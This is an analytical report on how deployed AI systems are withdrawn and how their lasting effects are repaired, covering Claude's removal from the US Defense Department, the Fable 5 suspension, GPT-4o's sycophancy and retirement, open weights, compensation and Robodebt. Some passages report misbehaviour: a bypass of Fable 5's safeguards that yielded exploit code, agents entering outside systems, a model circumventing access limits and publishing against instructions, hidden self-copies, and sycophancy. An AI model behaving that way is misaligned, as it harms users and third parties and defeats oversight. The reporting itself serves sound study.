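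On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave MeriTalk the same statement. The BBC also reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran.

The BBC's sources described Claude as still in wide use, and several said that analysts relied on it in Maven. That is hard to reconcile with a Maven migration finished months earlier. The accounts could still all be true if Claude was in use one week and gone the next, and if the late uses belonged to the remaining 10% or to activities that Davies had exempted. Michael had good reason to present the change as a success, and contractors who had built tools on Claude had reasons to stress how much the department needed it. Outsiders cannot check either side's account against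 the department's records.

Even the end date is less certain than the October statement suggests. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the department was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying it was not using Claude for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That would allow other uses, though he may just have been speaking loosely on live television.

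If the October statement is accurate, removal took 220 days from the first order. That is 39 days longer than Hegseth's six-month limit and 33 days longer than the memo's limit, but far less than the estimated 12 to 18 months. One likely reason is that the department began arranging replacements early. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that by 1 May it had agreed to the use of models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. The estimate may also be right for some individual systems but not for the department as a whole.

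The department has published no figures on lost output, so it is harder to judge whether the disruption was minimal. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed features missing from the department's own AI platform, such as the ability to build agents. Changing the model would not add those features, so the twelvefold difference does not measure the loss from removing Claude.

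### Waiting for the order to go away

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were busy building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

Waiting can be sensible for a single office. Suppose replacing Claude would cost $2 million and there is a 40% chance that the government will lift the ban in time. Waiting then saves $800,000 on average, and is worthwhile if the expected cost of being late is less than that. An order that people expect to be temporary therefore takes effect more slowly than one they believe is final, even if the technical work is identical. Contractors had a similar choice between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in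 a way that would let them put it back.

On 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months ran out, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in one of its two lawsuits. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, which allowed the department to go on excluding Claude. Ten days later, the department announced that it had stopped using Claude. The ruling may not have prompted this, because Michael had forecast two weeks before it that the department would finish by the end of September. In October, 17 former officials urged the court to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had challenged the ruling and that contractors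 who relied on its models still faced legal risk and disruption.

The appeals court also considered control, but from the customer's side. According to the law firm's summary, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. On this view, a customer that depends on a model also depends on its supplier's intentions.

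Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having several suppliers, or an exit plan like those some financial regulators demand, would make a forced removal easier. But keeping a second model ready costs money. In the example with 40 workflows, spending two days every three months checking each workflow on a second model would take 64 team-weeks a year, more than half the work of rebuilding them all once.

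### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

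Anthropic could stop the service quickly, but not for selected users only. The directive took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not require it to cut off.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern.

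Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to actively look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost 19 days after the shutdown.

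When the model returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested the model successfully in June would have had to repeat the tests.

There appear to be no published measurements of how the suspension affected customers. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who had access, and they had had it for only three days. If rebuilding a workflow takes three weeks, as in the example above, nobody could have rebuilt one around Fable 5 in that time. Most customers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before, since the directive did not affect Anthropic's other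 models.

Going back sometimes took more than changing one setting. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to search for every internal tool that might call the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version. A company with such tools could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. The lawyers also warned firms to check, before moving the work to Opus 4.8, whether their contracts, data rules or validation procedures required a new review. Even if a regulated firm has a working substitute, it may still have to certify it.

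### GPT-4o and its users

Individuals can depend on a model as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu, though GPT-4o had been the default model for most people until then. Many users protested. Some had fitted their work around the older model, and others missed its warm manner or thought of it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days. He later wrote that suddenly withdrawing a model people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

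Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the protest against GPT-4o's removal in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026). Users resisted mainly because they relied on the model in professional work or were attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that taking away users' choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective campaign. OpenAI might have met less resistance if it had made GPT-5 the default and left GPT-4o in the menu for a few months.

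OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so despite new protests. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to OpenAI. The company had meanwhile made its newer models warmer and added more settings for their personality. The 0.1% figure understates how many people cared, because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. It could also represent several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Programs that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface could continue to do so for the time being.

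The switching rule fits the professional users fairly well, since they could rewrite their prompts for another model, but it fits the attached users badly. Someone who values a particular manner of conversation may not regard any other model as a replacement, however capable it is, so there is no gain to offset the difficulty of switching. This could be a safety problem if a model does harm by agreeing with people too readily, because the users it harms most may also fight hardest to keep it.

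### Comparing the removals

| Case | In use since | Notice | Substitutes at the time | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the Defense Department | 2024 | Six months | No other company's model yet on classified systems | Just over seven months later, by the department's account |
| Fable 5 | Three days earlier | None | Older Claude models and competitors | Within about a day |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | May 2024 | None | GPT-5 | At once, but OpenAI reversed it within days |
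| GPT-4o, February 2026 | May 2024 | About two weeks | Improved GPT-5 models | On the announced date |

The times in the table do not measure the same thing, so they do not prove that integration turns a one-day job into a seven-month one. Anthropic stopped Fable 5 and left its customers to find their own replacements, while the Defense Department kept Claude running until it had replacements in place. If Hegseth had wanted Claude off on 27 February regardless of the disruption, the department could probably have stopped using it far sooner, but analysts would have had to do its work by hand in the first days of a war.

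The circumstances also differed in other ways. The department had used Claude for well over a year, so time in use and depth of integration grew together, and nobody can separate their effects with one case. The war made an interruption more dangerous, and the lawsuits gave people a reason to wait. Many of the staff also preferred Claude. Anthropic's customers may have liked Fable 5 just as much, but they could not delay its removal because the company had closed it. The biggest difference was the availability of substitutes. An ordinary customer had Opus 4.8 the same evening, whereas the department still had to get other companies' models onto its classified networks. GPT-4o complicates the pattern further, because OpenAI backed down despite having full technical control and a newer substitute ready.

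Comparing workloads within the Defense Department would reveal more about the effect of integration, because all its offices faced the same order, war and court cases. If the department published the date each workload moved and the number of workflows involved, researchers could see whether the more integrated workloads took longer. The last 10% to move would be especially interesting, since managers usually move the easy work first.

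## Effects that remain after a system is stopped

After the wholesaler cut off its payment agent, the 276 double payments were still in its suppliers' accounts. The work of repair depends on what a system leaves behind, which can be any of four things:

| What remains | Who could repair it | What repair takes | What greater reach adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | Everyone who holds a copy | Deleting every copy | More holders, many of them unknown |
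| Actions in other systems | Mostly the owners of those systems | A second action to offset each one, if any exists | More actions, and more outside firms to ask |
| Decisions about people | The organisation that made them, sometimes under pressure from a court | Refunds, compensation and the assessment of claims | More people with different losses |
| Material that later systems learn from | The developers of those systems | Filtering data or retraining models | More text in more places, and more models that learn from it |

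### Copies of the model

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights, which is why Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone in about a day. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for download. Because they are an ordinary file, copies work as well as the original and are easy to pass on. The developer can close its download page or change the licence for new users, but neither step deletes the copies people have already downloaded.

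In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on BitTorrent, a network in which users fetch files from one another's computers. Meta later got the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the weights, but it could not delete the copies people already had.

If N people hold a copy and each independently deletes it with probability d, then

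chance that no copy survives = d^N

If each holder of a copy of a model is independently 99% likely to comply with a recall, a recall from ten holders succeeds about 90% of the time. With 1,000 holders, the chance is about one in 23,000, and a single surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again. Those most likely to keep their copies include people who want to use the model for harm. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers a more speculative case, in which a system hides dormant copies of itself on other devices. He argues that responders must eliminate the threat before they lift emergency restrictions, or the incident could start again.

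Publishing weights also limits later corrections. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope people switch. Users can also remove safeguards, as Angell and colleagues did when they weakened a model's refusals.

Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

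The lag may be longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the average lag would be nearly eight months. A government that shut down a hosted model because of a dangerous ability might have only four to eight months before people could download a comparable model that nobody can withdraw.

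There is still a good case for open release. A supplier cannot cut off users who run a local copy, so a company with its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected when the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5. The copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, so earlier tests and certifications remain relevant. A fixed copy would answer the appeals court's concern that a supplier could send the Defense Department a harmful update. Organisations that normally use a hosted model can keep an open one as a fallback. Much of the research on rare failures also depended on open models.

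In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government watch for new risks. It was considering much weaker models than today's. The argument for openness remains strong for models whose worst plausible use is tolerable, but it is much weaker for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon, because publishing the weights is among the least corrigible decisions, in Collingridge's sense, that a developer can make.

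### Actions in other systems

Once an agent has sent a payment instruction, the bank has it. A Gulf News opinion article points out that stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and that preventing further changes to customer records does not correct the changes the agent has already made.

A single database can easily undo an unfinished task because it keeps the old value of every item the task changed and can restore it. Exchanges had a similar power over the trades they cancelled after the 2010 flash crash. No one has this power over a bank, a warehouse and an email provider together.

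*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a method that is now used to deal with effects that remain after a system is stopped, although its original purpose was to keep long database tasks from delaying short ones. The method splits a long task into a sequence of smaller transactions, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. If the sequence cannot finish, the system runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the completed steps. Usually, each step has its own compensating transaction, and the system runs these in reverse order, so if T₄ fails, it runs C₃, C₂ and then C₁.

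Compensation does not erase the original action. If a firm pays €1,500 by mistake and the recipient returns it, both payments stay on the bank statement. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) notes that other services can see and act on the original effect until the compensation runs, and that some steps, such as sending an email, have no compensation. The compensation also needs its own permissions and can fail, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026).

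Suppose someone halts the wholesaler's agent halfway through a day's 600 invoices. The agent approves each invoice in the accounts, instructs the bank to pay it, sends the warehouse a "paid" mark and emails the supplier. It has finished 299 invoices, six of which were actually payment reminders. For the 300th, it has sent the payment instruction but received no reply.

- *The 293 correct payments* need no repair. A program that reversed the whole batch would try to recover money that the wholesaler really owed.
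- *The six duplicates* need compensation in reverse order. A clerk cannot unsend the emails, so she sends corrections. She cancels the "paid" marks, but the warehouse software may already have reordered stock, and the seller has to agree to cancel that order. Each supplier then has to return €1,500. Only the last step, reversing the approval in the accounts, is completely under the wholesaler's control.
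- *The 300th payment* is uncertain, because the bank may have paid and its reply may have got lost. Sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice, while assuming that it worked could leave the supplier unpaid. The clerk has to ask the bank first.
- *The other 300 invoices* need no reversal, but somebody still has to process them.

Good records make this work much faster. Over the 23 working days of the original fault, the agent handled about 13,800 invoices. If the firm had linked every payment to the document that triggered it, staff could list the 276 duplicates and check them in about nine hours, at two minutes each. Without those links, they would need 460 hours to check all the invoices. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends such links, but only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's changes.

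A system's wider reach makes compensation harder because each extra action may need another firm's cooperation. If a hundred wholesalers had the same fault, their suppliers would receive 27,600 refund requests, and a large supplier might get hundreds at once. The suppliers would also bear some of the cost of a mistake they had no part in. During tests in 2026, agents from more than one AI laboratory got into outside organisations' systems, so third parties had to do part of the repair.

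Several proposals would prepare for repair before an agent acts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would sort actions by whether an organisation can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) would have outside systems treat an agent's changes as tentative until somebody confirms them. If the bank held the agent's payments for a day, the wholesaler could cancel that day's duplicates without asking suppliers for refunds, though all its suppliers would be paid a day later. Such schemes need cooperation from banks and other firms whose systems were designed for people, who send fewer and more careful requests.

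If another AI model organises the repair, it could make mistakes that the firm would also have to repair. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an existing tool, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out the details of each compensating step.

### Decisions about people: Australia's Robodebt

Refunding money does not undo the harm caused by losing it. The best-documented example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It used a simple formula rather than AI that learns, but it shows what repair involves after an automated system has made decisions about hundreds of thousands of people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

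Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly:

assumed fortnightly income = reported income / number of fortnights in the period

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stops working and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified benefit rule, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She earned nothing during her 13 fortnights on the benefit, so she was entitled to all of it. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$500 in each. This produces a false overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on the benefit, or a debt of A$2,600, to which the scheme could add a 10% penalty. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of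 income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially prone to such errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, officials used differences between tax and benefit records only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact payment details. Robodebt dropped this check and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's advice on its website was to keep payslips for only six months, at least when the scheme began.

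After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. In the 2015 pilots, about 40% of people had made contact. If someone didn't reply, or just confirmed the yearly total, the system averaged their income. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. The technology magazine Information Age reported that 526,000 people received debt notices in all.

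The harm was public knowledge within about three months. By December 2016, newspapers were reporting false debts and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained the averaging error to the minister. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, but it continued averaging until 19 November 2019. In the wholesaler's loss formula, most of the delay was therefore the almost three years it took to decide to stop, after the months it took to notice the problem.

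The delay came from officials' failure to act on legal warnings, not from a technical obstacle. The social services department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. When a tribunal ruled against averaged debts, officials recalculated those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. In August 2018, a law firm told the department in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised or acted on it. Two court cases in 2019 forced a change. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Automation did not create the rule, since a manual version in 2015 had used the same data, but it let the government apply a bad rule about fifty times faster than its officers had reviewed files.

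The government could return payments fairly easily because it had records of who had paid what. In May 2020, it announced it would refund the debts. The refunds came to A$746 million for some 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each. It also wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The legal magazine LSJ reports about 430,000 reimbursed debts, which would mean some people had more than one.

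Compensation has taken much longer. The government settled a class action in November 2020, and claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that their lawyers had not seen, and the claimants challenged the settlement. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Michelle Rowland, then attorney-general, said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

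Paying compensation at this scale is itself expensive. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set aside about A$404 million of the A$475 million for claims, and most of the rest for the company that had financed the case. It allowed up to another A$60 million for administration, or about 15 cents for every dollar of claims. Claimants could choose an individual assessment or a fixed payment, which is quick to make because nobody has to work out each person's losses. The proposed fixed payments were A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid false debts. Three-hour assessments for all 381,000 people who received refunds would occupy about 670 full-time staff for a year. Services Australia says that the law firm running the scheme expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after averaging ended.

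Money could not repair all the harm. People had taken out loans, used credit cards or drained their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe, and the Commission described many as traumatised. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The settlement provides up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. If a false debt contributed to someone's death, their estate can also claim, as can people close to them who became ill after the death.

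The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, publishing explanations in plain language, and giving independent experts access to the underlying rules. These measures would mainly expose errors sooner. They would not by themselves make a government act on those errors, since journalists, lawyers and a tribunal had all identified Robodebt's error before the government acted.

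### Material that later systems learn from

Text written by an AI model can enter the training data of later models, often without their developers' knowledge. Developers collect much of this data from the web, where pages may stay online for years after the model that wrote them has been shut down. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, examined 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive. Detection software classified about half of the recent ones as mainly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and developers filter the pages they collect, so the share in training data could be much smaller.

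One fear is *model collapse*, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text the previous one had written. Successive models first lost rare content and eventually produced nonsense. Keeping 10% of the original human text greatly reduced the damage.

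Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the result depends on whether new text replaces the old or joins it. In a simple statistical model, if one round of training adds an error e, then after n rounds

error if new text replaces old = n × e

error if new text joins old ≤ e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

In a linear regression model where one round of training produces an error of e, 20 rounds of training only on the previous round's output produce an error of 20e. If each round's output is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.65e. New text on the web mostly adds to old text rather than replacing it, so a general collapse in model quality seems unlikely as long as developers keep using older human writing.

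After a model is stopped, particular errors and habits can still spread to models trained on its output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers that did not mention animals. A second model trained on these lists named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, so the risk is mostly for developers who train new models on the output of closely related ones. Filtering training data for objectionable words may also miss some of what a faulty model has passed on.

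A developer who finds unwanted material in the training data can remove it and retrain the model from scratch, but this costs about as much as the original training. *Machine unlearning* is meant to achieve the same result with much smaller changes to the finished model, but so far it often hides knowledge instead of erasing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the others, even though the retraining had not included those answers.

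Even routine changes to a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of this compression on models unlearned with methods that try to protect their other abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but 83% after compression.

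Filtering data before training works better, at least for some subjects. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and the models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering also requires a developer to know what to exclude before training begins, and it cannot remove knowledge from models that people have already downloaded.

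## Staged release and central hosting: how wide use can improve control

The best argument that people need not lose control of a system as its reach grows starts with central hosting. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, but nobody can recall a model from people who have downloaded it. Supporters of this argument add that millions of users find common faults faster than any test team could, and that a widely used product attracts scrutiny from journalists, researchers and regulators and earns enough to pay engineers to fix it. If they are right, a large hosted service may be easier to control than a small one.

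### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of systems and learning from how people use each one to make the next safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. It therefore treated early systems with great caution, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects gradual progress, in which case, it says, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

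The argument depends on lessons from one system applying to the next. OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might limit those to trusted users or controlled settings.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The objection is serious where failures are rare and severe, because tests before release can seldom supply such evidence. A cautious developer can still learn from release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, which it published in four steps during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest.

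How much a developer learns from wide use depends on what users notice and report. A fixed team of reviewers takes just as long to find a fault however large the service is, but users' reports increase with use. Let V be the number of uses per day, p the chance that a use fails, u the share of failures that users report, and m the number of reports the developer needs to recognise a pattern. Then, on average,

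days until the developer recognises the fault = m / (V × p × u)

failures by then = m / u

Suppose one request in 100,000 fails, users report 1% of failures, and the developer needs 20 reports to recognise the fault. If the service handles 100 million requests a day, the developer gets ten reports a day and recognises the fault in two days. With a million requests a day, this takes 200 days. The service fails 2,000 times before discovery in both cases, so wider use leads to earlier discovery but not to fewer failures beforehand. In 200 days, a customer could rebuild its procedures around the faulty system and dismiss the staff who used to do the work, but it could do very little of this in two days. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore less severe when a service gains users faster than those users come to depend on it.

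The calculation only applies to failures that users can see. Someone who gets a wrong recipe can complain, but a job applicant may never find out that a model wrongly ranked them low. The developer also has to act on the reports, which the Australian government failed to do when people disputed their Robodebt notices.

Developers can sometimes learn from a model's use while it still has few users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got around restrictions on what it could access, which the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added software that monitors a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even if the result is not. When the company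 replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence for trying a system on a small scale before releasing it widely, though it comes from the developer. It also shows that a small number of users doesn't guarantee a small effect. The model published one result on a public website against its instructions, and outsiders had used the result before OpenAI withdrew it.

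### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known correction of a widely used model was complete five days after the release began. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

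The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

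Tests on prepared questions generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of other users, the small group with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose the favourable results over the testers' unease and released the update.

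OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users excessively and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

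In terms of the wholesaler's loss formula, OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem and some hours to decide on and apply a partial fix. The full correction took another day or two to take effect. The rollback was quick because OpenAI ran every copy of the model, still had the earlier version, and acted before users had time to build anything around the update. When the company withdrew the whole of GPT-4o that August, after more than a year of use, protests forced it to bring the model back within days.

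Many people used the faulty version before OpenAI corrected it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If only half of them used the updated model between Friday and Sunday, that would be 250 million people. The rollback could stop the flattery, but it could not undo decisions people had already made because the model encouraged them. OpenAI's accounts give no figures for such harm.

The episode supports the claim that wide use exposes faults, since public complaints revealed in three days what the company's measurements had missed. It also drew outside scrutiny that a sycophantic model with a thousand users would probably not have received. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already approached him about the story (Willison, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* later examined the episode, prompted by a *New York Times* article about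 people harmed by chatbot conversations.

The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed a full release to discover the problem, because its testers had sensed something wrong and a specific test for sycophancy might have confirmed their suspicion. The company has since promised to add such tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers. It also acknowledged that no update to such a widely used model is really small.

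### What a staged release reveals

In a *staged release*, a developer widens access step by step and checks the results before each step. Suppose again that a service gets 100 million requests a day and that an update makes one in 100,000 fail. If the developer gives the update to 1% of users, it handles a million requests a day, and about ten of them fail. With a full release, 1,000 requests would fail each day.

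Suppose that monitoring software records every failure, the developer recognises the fault after 20 of them, and a correction then takes a day. The expected number of failures is

total failures = 20 + share of traffic × 1,000 × days to correct

With a full release, the developer sees 20 failures in about 29 minutes, but another 1,000 follow while it works on the correction. With a 1% release, it takes two days to see 20 failures, but only 10 more follow during the correction, so the total falls from 1,020 to 30. Staging slows discovery but still reduces harm, because most of the failures in a full release happen after the developer knows about the fault.

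Staged release requires good monitoring. If the developer relied on users who report 1% of failures, the 1% release would produce one report every ten days. After a week, the developer would probably have no reports and might widen access.

A staged release can miss rarer faults even with perfect monitoring. A fault in one request in 100 million would appear about once a day in the full service, but a 1% release would take 100 days on average to show it once. A one-week trial would have a 93% chance of missing it. The developer could make the trial longer or larger, or use the methods for forecasting rare failures, but for the most severe harms even one occurrence during the trial may be unacceptable.

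Some harms develop too slowly for a short trial to detect. People take months to become attached to a chatbot or lose a skill, and an organisation may take a year to dismiss the staff who could do the work without the system. The GPT-4o ratings had a similar weakness, because a user can like each flattering answer and still be worse off after weeks of them. A developer can keep a small comparison group on the old version for a year, but by then most of its other users may depend on the new one.

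A trial also cannot show effects that arise only when nearly everyone uses a system. A trader who tests a program with 1% of the market's volume does not see what happens when the other 99% start selling on the same signal. Meta's chronological feed experiment had the same limit. Releasing a system to an entire town or company at once can reveal more, because the people who affect one another all have it. But the result may not apply to a whole country, and a trial within one country reveals little about markets or networks that cross borders.

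### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society already adopts AI in stages, without any central plan. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but took decades to spread through the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products and people using those products. Use spreads slowly because organisations have to change their procedures, training and sometimes their buildings. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, nearly 40 years after the first central power station.

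Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They studied about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars have taken over 20 years to develop, because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that caution often helps companies compete. Waymo expanded conservatively and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

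They conclude from this that a system would have to perform well in less important work long before anyone let it make critical decisions. If that is right, the people responsible would usually find a fault while its consequences were still limited, and they would not integrate the system faster than they learned about it.

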